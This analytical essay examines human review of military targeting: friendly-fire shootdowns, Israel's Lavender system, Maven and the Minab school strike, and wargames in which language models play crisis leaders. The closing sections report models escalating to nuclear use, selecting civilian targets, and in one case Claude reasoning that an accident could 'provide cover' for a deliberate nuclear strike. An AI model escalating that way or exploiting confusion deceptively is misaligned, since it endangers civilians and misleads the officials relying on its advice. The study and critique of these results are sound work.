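Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's 152-page investigation in detail. Gettysburg had mistaken a friendly jet for an anti-ship cruise missile, a weapon that Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at American ships. Identification equipment had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening, and the IFF system had faults that the carrier group had mostly left unrepaired. The crew assumed that both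 were working and believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Someone or something had also tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly".

According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the carrier group had launched its first attack on the Houthis hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. Investigators found that Gettysburg's captain had low situation awareness and that the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain it.

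After the launch, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The officer responsible for monitoring the battle did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then, one missile had destroyed a jet and the other had exploded in the sea. Air Force Times does not report how long the captain had to decide before firing, or whether the combat system recommended firing. The incident is therefore strong evidence of bad information and slow correction, but it does little to show that anyone trusted a machine too much.

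*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), the Navy's own summary, lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser as causes. Forceful backup means that colleagues press a doubt until somebody deals with it. On the Vincennes, too, an officer who said the aircraft might be an airliner was acknowledged, but nobody checked. The Gettysburg's captain also had doubts that evening. He was surprised that commanders had reassigned strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, and he called his superiors about it.

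### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking.

The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles!* (2026), reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, although the wording above might suggest missiles fired from the ground. The damage fits the Journal's account, because it was concentrated around the tails, where a small heat-seeking missile would hit. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that, if genuine, shows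 the pilot close enough to have probably recognised at least one of the jets. It was unclear whether the pilot had made a mistake or fired at American aircraft on purpose.

The military announced an investigation, but no final finding appears to be public. In June, *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) still described the account of the Kuwaiti F/A-18 as uncorroborated. By then, Iranian pilots had claimed on state television that their low-level raid caused the confusion, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. In September, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that Congressional Research Service data listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses, which confirms the kind of accident but does not explain why it happened.

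If the reports are right, a person seems to have made this mistake without a computer recommending the target. A pilot on air defence would normally send an IFF query and, without a friendly reply, try to identify the aircraft by sight. A former fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*) that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. But it isn't clear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on, or what a controller on the ground may have told the Kuwaiti pilot.

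A 1994 case is better evidence that people make such mistakes unaided. Two American F-15 pilots looked at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi gunships and shot them down, killing 26 people. The most recent case is too new to interpret. According to a military statement in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026), an F-16 pilot ejected near the strait on 4 December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

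### Where the mistakes began

The operators on Vincennes, in both Patriot shootdowns and on Gettysburg had to decide about an aircraft or track that had already been misidentified. The causes were a stray transponder reply, a dead transponder, radar interference and a failing network. More time would have helped only if the operators had used it to correct the data. On Vincennes, a glance at the adviser's console would have shown that the aircraft was not descending, but not that it was wrongly labelled an F-14. The Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had been able to see the wider air picture, and Gettysburg might have learned from a radio call to the carrier that the carrier's jets were still in the air.

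The crews also went wrong in different ways. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado accepted the computer's classification, which looks like automation bias. The Vincennes crew believed each other over correct data from the computer. This hardly counts as algorithm aversion, because Aegis had made no recommendation to reject and the key people never looked at the altitude. Telling crews to trust computers less might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made the mistake on Vincennes more likely. A better instruction would specify which reading to check before firing and who should check it.

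### The interceptions that accident reports leave out

Accidents get investigated and receive much more attention than successful interceptions or false alarms that an operator caught. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines the role of operators in the mistaken shootdowns of Iran Air 655 and two other airliners, and in the Patriot incidents. Such cases can show how human control fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

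Patriot's record in 2003 looks much better with the successes included. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, so they were not the hardest targets. But Hawley says engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for people to control each step, so automation accounts for much of this success.

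By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, mistakenly shot down friendly aircraft. The risk to a pilot on any one flight was much lower, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500.

The number of friendly aircraft also determines how far a crew should believe an alarm. Suppose the software recognises all nine real missiles but sometimes mistakes a friendly flight for one. Over 41,000 flights:

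| Friendly flights mistaken for a missile | Expected false alarms | Real missiles | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

When friendly flights far outnumber missiles, software that correctly identifies 99.9% of friendly flights can still be wrong in four out of five alarms. If the same software faced 100 missiles and only 100 friendly flights, nearly every alarm would be real. The board could therefore reasonably want more operator control in Iraq while Hawley defends near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack.

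Investigators cannot tell from these figures whether the operators helped. They need to know how many times the system wrongly marked a friendly aircraft as a target, and in what share of those cases a person prevented the shot. Two shootdowns could result from two false alarms that operators missed, or from 200 false alarms of which operators caught 198. The board's public summary does not give the number that operators caught.

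Investigators also need to know how many real threats operators let through or engaged too late. In 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine missiles in time, so the operators apparently did not weaken the defence. If they prevented even one mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft, human supervision was worth having in that war. It might not be worth having in a war where hesitation let several missiles through.

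One war may be too short to measure the operators' catch rate. If operators had caught two of four false alarms, the catch rate would be 50%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 93%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way would take roughly 96 false alarms. At one false alarm per 10,000 flights, that would require 960,000 flights, about 23 times as many as in the 2003 war.

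More recent fighting offers more engagements to study. According to a chart in the Gettysburg investigation, Houthi forces had tried to attack the US Navy more than 200 times since October 2023. But that count does not show which interceptions were automated and which were directed by people, or how often somebody stopped a shot. Armed forces could collect this information from console recordings. As early as 1988, the tapes from Vincennes recorded many operators' individual button presses. Analysts could use similar records to study near misses and ordinary watches as well as accidents, and use simulators to produce false alarms, which are rare.

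## Targeting in Gaza and Iran: cases in which volume limited review

In Israel's campaign in Gaza and the American campaign against Iran in 2026, time was short mostly because of commanders' demand for targets. Many of the targets were buildings or people at home, unlike the incoming threats that give an air-defence crew only seconds to decide. Neither military has published its review records, so most of the evidence comes from anonymous officers and officials who spoke to journalists.

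### Lavender and the Gospel

Israeli intelligence officers have described two targeting systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures that it links to militants, while Lavender marks individual people. *'Lavender'* (2024), an article by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, is based on interviews with six officers. They said the software learned from surveillance data what known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had in common, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. They also said that officers chose the cut-off score and that, at the peak, about 37,000 people were above it.

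Such software greatly increased the number of targets produced. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. Analysts would need a far larger staff to debate each of 100 targets a day as thoroughly as they could when they got one a week.

Early in the war that began in October 2023, staff manually checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and found about 90% of them correct. Abraham's sources said the army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a woman on the list had to be a mistake.

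That check catches only one kind of error. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. Many of these people would have been men. If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. Spending two minutes instead of 20 seconds confirming their sex would have cleared none of the men among them. To catch these errors, the reviewers needed the intelligence behind the score as much as more time.

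The 20-second figure is one officer's description of the work in the early weeks, so it may not reflect the average for the campaign. The Israeli military also denied much of the story. In a statement to the Guardian, it said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The directives may well require this, but that would not disprove the officers' accounts of what they did in practice.

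### The rules that commanders set

Later reporting emphasized commanders' rules more than the software. A New York Times investigation, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), described an order issued hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, and extended attacks to thousands of militants and sites that had not been priorities. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had often approved a strike only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The military acknowledged that it had changed its rules but said its forces had acted lawfully.

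Even a perfect reviewer could not have prevented the deaths that these rules allowed. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes that each kill five bystanders, and ten of the strikes target the wrong person. A reviewer who cancelled those ten would save the ten mistaken targets and 50 bystanders, or 60 civilians in total. A rule that reduced bystander deaths from five per strike to two would save 300.

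The rules and the software also reinforced each other. Once commanders allowed attacks on junior militants in their homes, the army needed many more names than analysts could find by hand. According to the New York Times, the army used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find more. Lavender could supply the names, but a long list would have been much less useful under the older limits on civilian deaths.

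### How the Maven Smart System builds a strike list

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it works. Maven combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise relevant documents. Maven can then suggest targets and help staff compare ways of attacking each one, including the fuel and munitions required. Staff assemble the plan by clicking and dragging within one program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. A commander decides whether to carry out the strike.

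The AI mostly helps to find moving or previously unknown targets. Fixed sites usually come from a list that analysts have built up over decades. US Central Command (CENTCOM) maintains the list, military lawyers examine it, and people look at the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Maven can therefore speed up planning an attack on a building without anyone having found out whether its description on the list is still correct.

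Accounts differ on how much the AI contributed to target selection in Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti writes that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Both could be true, since suggesting a target differs from deciding to hit it. Neither account shows how many of the suggested targets were new rather than from the old list.

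US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In July, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on when checking starts, as a calculation with guessed review times shows. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image and a public map takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets on the day of the attack would need 21 reviewers, as in the earlier example of the load formula. One person could do it in about four weeks if the list existed beforehand. If a proper check took two hours, it would need 250 people on the day or about a dozen over the four weeks. After the first day, the campaign still averaged about 400 targets a day, which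 would have kept about 100 reviewers busy at two hours per target.

### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Classes were under way, with 170 to 264 pupils present, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. After the first explosion, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. A second missile then hit the prayer room.

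Just Security reports three missiles, while Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two. According to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by 95.5 WSB, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), the number of munitions and the complete list of the dead are still unknown.

The reported death tolls also differ. The Minab prosecutor's final count, cited by Crust News, is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. O'Connor also gives 156. Just Security had earlier reported at least 165, and a July letter from 25 US senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175. According to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Iranian state media reported 182 dead, 168 of them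 children. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed, but it comes from an Iranian official and nobody has independently confirmed it.

The school building had once been part of the intended target, a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show the two in one compound. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school. According to Just Security, the watchtowers were gone, the asphalt had a sports field painted on it and the walls were decorated in blue and pink. The school had also had an online presence for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that classification when they created the coordinates for the strike.

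### The chances to correct the target list

According to press reports cited in the senators' letter, an American analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but recorded this in a digital tool not connected to the database used to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in the following years, but nobody updated that database.

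The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two other intelligence databases had never been linked to the authoritative one. The analyst recognised the school, which was the difficult part, but the organisation lost that information.

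The New York Times found that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, The Decoder reports. The imagery's age does not fully explain the mistake. If the finding is right, it dated from about 2019, three years after the fence and the school's entrance appeared in satellite images. Someone who carefully compared the imagery with the database entry might have questioned the target without a newer picture. Newer pictures existed, including one from December 2025 that appeared to show many people playing in the school yard.

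That last image comes from CNN's reporting, which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarised in 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. CNN's sources also said that Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed junior officers for more targets, just before the war and for weeks after it began. Officers and analysts did not have time to update every entry, so they started with the targets that seemed most dangerous to US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, stayed out of date.

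Both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that staff had to update the information before using it. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two of CNN's sources said the reason was "expediency". Common Dreams explains this as a reluctance to delay the target lists at the start of the war.

US procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check whether the information behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step for strikes on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting.

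Starting with the launchers was sensible, because a launcher can move or fire. The more serious mistake was leaving the unchecked targets on the list. A rule that removed any target whose information nobody had updated would have spared the school without delaying any attack on a launcher. The US military could have attacked the base after checking where its boundary ran.

### What investigators have found

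The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. Investigators did not yet know exactly how the data had reached CENTCOM. The Washington Post (2026) quoted a person familiar with the strike who said there had initially been "some confusion on why it was on the target list". Other officials had thought the building was an arms depot.

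An officer from outside CENTCOM led the full investigation and submitted a report in April. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor wrote about the case. Multiple media reports have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI, but O'Connor does not explain what the over-reliance was. Staff might have assumed that Maven had checked the data, or software might have proposed the building and nobody questioned the suggestion, and those two mistakes would need different safeguards.

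The military normally also assesses a strike's results in up to three stages. Cohen reports that the first two were complete within a week and indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third, in which Defense Intelligence Agency analysts usually study all the relevant images and intelligence. An American official told CNN that the separate investigation replaced this stage. Other sources said the two could have run at the same time, and that CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to the investigation's interviews.

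The restriction could have affected later strikes. One of CNN's sources said officials "knew within days" that old information had caused the mistake. Thousands more strikes followed that month, and the staff preparing them needed to know which kinds of database entry to distrust. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. Lewis is right that an armed force can't learn from mistakes it doesn't examine, but a check after the strike would have been too late to protect the children at Minab.

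### The case that people and databases failed

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blamed the strike on human error. Analysts had put the base on a target list through the usual process, then missed the changes in the satellite images or recorded them where targeting staff would not look. An internet search would have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Just Security compares the strike with the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which reportedly resulted from an outdated map and happened long before anything like Maven existed.

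This account is persuasive about where the error came from. The wrong classification was years old, and no public evidence shows that an AI system created it. Officials also told reporters in March that an AI-assisted mapping tool was unlikely to have been the cause.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in much more information than people can. Whether it would have avoided the mistake depends on what staff ask it to examine. Software that compares old and new satellite images could well have detected the fence, but software that reads targets from MIDB would repeat the wrong classification. Just Security warns that in the second case Maven would have made an old error look like the result of careful analysis. A planner who sees the building on a modern display beside current data may reasonably assume that the classification is current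 too.

The US military had image-comparison software, but reviewers usually requested this analysis after noticing something odd about a target. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone had requested it for Minab. The software should instead compare images of every site on the list first, so that people can then examine those that seem to have changed. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, reviewers would have 50 to study closely.

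Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Better databases would not fix that shortage. The Pentagon had sharply reduced an office that Congress created to prevent mistaken attacks on civilians, according to Wyoming Public Media's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

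### The case that tempo removed the checks

According to the opposing account, large target lists always contain errors, which is why armed forces check them before attacking, so the failure of those checks needs explaining. CNN's sources suggest that haste was the cause. They said commanders knew that much of the information was out of date but went ahead because updating it would have slowed the delivery of targets.

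Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each target, so mistakes are inevitable. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Lewis says that civilian deaths often result from assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that only copies existing procedures can speed up this kind of error.

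This explains why the warnings had no effect better than a faulty database does, but it does not prove that AI set the pace. The administration had spent weeks planning the war, according to the senators' letter. The school was not going to move, and American leaders chose the day of the attack. They could have ordered the same rush with older software, though their staff might not have managed to turn so many entries into strike plans in time.

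The available evidence fits a combination of both accounts. People created the error and failed to correct it, and the demand for targets led commanders to skip the update that would probably have exposed it. Maven's contribution is uncertain, but by speeding up planning it may have made verification the bottleneck, since verification still depended on a small staff and a database that people updated by hand. If so, the software was part of the cause even if all its outputs were correct.

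### What a review could have caught

The error was in the target file, so someone who checked only that file would have approved the strike, however long they spent reading. Just Security notes that a lawyer who relied on the file would have approved the strike too.

A review using any of several other sources would probably have caught the error. The fence and entrances were visible from above, public listings included the school, and the analyst's note identified it. None of these checks required unusual skill or days of observation. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "clearly identifiable", according to Crust News. Some targeting experts have since proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and sending any contradiction to a person.

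Lavender's targets would have been harder to check. A satellite image can show that a building is a school, but there is no quick way to confirm that a man belongs to Hamas. Reviewers would have had to read intercepted messages, consider why the software had given him a high score and perhaps wait for more evidence. Some cases would still have been uncertain. A ten-minute check might therefore make a list of fixed buildings much safer but do little for a list of people, and an army without time to review every name at length would have to approve fewer of them.

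### Records that would settle the dispute

The most useful record for Minab would be the time staff spent on each target, broken down by target type. If they spent an hour on each launcher and almost no time on the school, the shortage of time explains much of what went wrong. If they also spent an hour on the school and still approved it, the information or the reviewers' skill was more to blame than faster planning. Access logs could show whether anyone opened a recent image, and whether the officers who approved the strike saw the warning or only a finished plan that no longer included it.

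The rejection rate would help to show whether Minab was an isolated mistake. Suppose analysts updated the information on 400 of the first day's targets and removed eight, or 2%, that turned out to be civilian sites. If another 600 targets went ahead without an update, the same rate would imply that about 12 of them were civilian sites. The real figure could be higher, because the entries that were not updated were probably older. A rejection rate near zero would mean little unless a separate team rechecked a random sample.

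The Israeli military could test the claims about Lavender in a similar way. Its logs should record how long officers spent on each name, what intelligence they opened and how many names they rejected. To separate the software's effect from that of the rules, investigators could compare the rate of misidentification in strikes on people Lavender had marked with the rate in strikes on people analysts had found by hand, under the same limit on civilian deaths. If the rates were equal, the argument that Lavender made targeting less accurate would be much weaker. The commanders who set the limit and decided how many names they wanted would then bear more of the blame.

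## Does faster, automated decision-making make a crisis escalate?

A wrongful strike in a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states could start a war as well as kill the people it hits. Many analysts think automation makes this more likely. They often attribute the risk to "speed", but the word covers several causal claims that need different evidence.

### Four ways automation could make a crisis worse

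Leaders need time to back down. A government that wants to show restraint has to send a message, and the other side has to receive it, believe it and change its orders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*). If forces exchange fire every few minutes, a message that takes an hour to take effect cannot stop the next exchange.

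Two automated systems might also react to each other, as trading programs did in the 2010 market crash. Suppose each side answers the other's last action with one that is r times as strong. After n responses,

strength = starting strength × rⁿ

If each response is 1.2 times as strong as the one before, thirteen responses make the clash almost eleven times as intense. That would take 13 days for staffs that need a day for each response, and 13 seconds for machines that need a second. If each response is 0.8 times as strong as the one before, thirteen responses shrink the clash to about 5% of its starting strength, however fast they come. In this simple model, faster responses leave people less time to notice that a clash is growing and stop it, but they do not affect whether it grows.

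False information can cause escalation even when no weapon fires automatically. If software misidentifies a ship or a missile, a commander may act on the report before anyone checks it. The danger depends on whether checking the report takes longer than preparing to act.

An AI model may also recommend attacks more often than human staff would. This would be dangerous even if a leader had a week to decide, because extra time helps only if the leader uses it to question the advice.

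### The case that automation could give leaders more time

Faster analysis of a nuclear warning could give leaders more time to decide, but Amoroso and colleagues fear that checking the software could use up the minutes it saves.

AI could also help before a crisis begins. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests using AI to explore many ways a war might unfold, so that leaders can see where escalation tends to run out of control and where they could contain it. It argues that strategic catastrophes come less from irrationality than from overconfidence in simple models of how a war will go.

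Using language models to explore future wars is sensible in one respect, because planners can study the results for months. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists time for human review and clear criteria for judging the output among the features of lower-risk applications. Clear criteria are harder to find here because, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out, there have been no nuclear wars between states to compare the results with. The article adds that wargames produce data about people, whose choices reflect their careers, cultures and tolerance for risk. Games between language models, however many are run, might show only how the models play.

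AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders will not hand nuclear decisions to a machine, because elected leaders would lose office for proposing it and authoritarian leaders dislike sharing power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch. These are good reasons to doubt that a computer will start a nuclear war by itself, but false reports and bad advice can still mislead a leader who keeps full authority over the weapons.

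*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects more generally that predictions of AI-driven escalation tend to rest on strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. A president who doubts the software might instead wait for confirmation. Researchers can't start real crises to test whether leaders would wait, so they use games.

### Wargames in which people commanded the machines

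RAND, an American research organisation, ran one of the first such games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, which was about a future conflict involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. The players were people, but they commanded forces that included many autonomous systems, and they could decide how much freedom to give those systems.

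In Wong and colleagues' wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also switched their forces to more autonomous settings to signal resolve. This is worrying because using the settings as a threat gives people less chance to stop the next shot. The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

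The game is better evidence that this kind of escalation can happen than that it is likely. It was a single exploratory game, and the same players did not play a matching game with slower forces. They may also have taken risks they would have avoided with real lives at stake.

Requiring human approval for each shot does not remove the risk of an accident. The Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a more recent game in which a team playing Chinese generals adopted a new AI-enabled weapon system but insisted on giving the final order to fire. The system malfunctioned and killed Americans anyway, and the two countries came close to war. The malfunction was part of a fictional scenario, so the game can show how players react to one but not how often a real weapon would fire without approval.

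### Security experts and language models in the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and models played the same game. The 214 human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia, and played in 48 teams. Each team advised an imaginary US president about a confrontation near Taiwan between an American carrier group and many small Chinese militia vessels. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

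The game had two moves. In the first, teams recommended a response and decided how freely the navy could use a new AI weapon. In the second, they had to respond again after the president had used the weapon, regardless of their recommendation, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played separately. In the main comparison, a single model wrote a discussion among six imaginary advisers and then gave the team's choices. Lamparth and colleagues ran 80 such games for each set-up.

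GPT-3.5 selected 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models behaved less like the experts. In the first move, all three models selected the seemingly cautious option "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

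Lamparth and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of de-escalatory ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored below the human teams when they gave their choices directly. Writing out a discussion first raised their scores towards the human level, while GPT-4o's went above it. Payne's summary of the study, that models were significantly more aggressive than people, is therefore too simple. A staff officer who asked for a quick answer could get different advice from one who asked the same model to debate the question first.

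The models also responded oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation, perhaps because protecting American lives ranked higher. When Lamparth and colleagues described every adviser as a strict pacifist or every adviser as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not detectably change. The imaginary advisers also rarely disagreed, so a leader who read the transcript might have mistaken their agreement for a consensus among independent people.

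The experts weren't especially peaceful either. Of the human teams that acted aggressively in the first move, 94% did so again in the second. Of those that began with de-escalation, 65% turned aggressive after the misfire, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for the other two models. The gap between the human teams and GPT-4 is too small to show a difference.

Lamparth and colleagues told some teams of experts that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and found no effect on the teams' decisions. This might mean that experts ignore a system's error rate when they decide how much freedom to give it, but the study was too small to establish that. With 24 teams in each group, it could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 50% to 87% in the share of teams allowing automatic use.

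The study did not test decision speed, and its models are now old. Its most lasting lesson is that such studies need human teams for comparison, because without them nobody could tell whether the models' choices were unusual.

### Models playing against each other

Several other studies have no human players. One is Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), now mainly of historical interest. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes the experiment, in which five models played countries in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five escalated at first, with sudden, unpredictable jumps, some of them nuclear. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human ratings of its answers, escalated most.

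*Managing Escalation* also tested two simple, non-technical changes to the game, which substantially reduced escalation. A bias this easy to reduce is less alarming than a fixed one, but only if the people using the model in a crisis know about the bias and have made the changes beforehand.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined which targets models choose in 90 simulated crises across three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 all selected civilian objects for attack, at rates from 16.7% to 66.7% depending on the model. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90, so an armed force's choice of model affects how much risk it imposes on civilians.

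Drinkall gave each strike a simulated value for civilian casualties. The average rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. An officer who reviewed one recommendation at a time could easily miss this drift, since each strike might look only slightly worse than the last. But the simulations had no human comparison group, and human commanders may also accept more civilian deaths as a war goes on. Drinkall does not claim that the results predict how specially adapted military systems would behave.

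### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

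At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Some of this aggression came from the game's design. One of the two leaders had a risk-tolerant profile, and some scenarios included a statement that the opportunity "may not come again". Every game ended with a winner, so two cautious players could not both do well by keeping the peace. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards. It would be fairer to compare it with the rate among people playing the same game, since real leaders do not play for points.

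The games offer some evidence that two automated systems reacting to each other need not keep escalating. In a scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 playing against itself never went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. In the earlier formula, r depended on which models were playing, though each pairing played only one game.

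Payne's simulation also included accidents, in which a model's chosen action was occasionally replaced with a more aggressive one and only that model was told the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into the maximum one. Some models took advantage of the confusion instead of correcting it. In one game, Claude wrote in its reasoning that its own accident could "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move.

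### What the deadlines showed

The most relevant result on speed seems to come from games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline that it lost all four of its games against other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level per game rose from 175, around nuclear posturing, to 900, beyond a strategic nuclear threat.

Payne concludes that developers should test models under time pressure, because a model that looks safe without a deadline may not be safe with one. This is good advice, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline. No scenario was run both with and without one, and the stakes differed between scenarios. GPT-5.2's deadline games included a fight for a regime's survival and a fear of a nuclear first strike, while its open-ended games were about alliances and shifts of power. Payne acknowledges that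 the design cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario.

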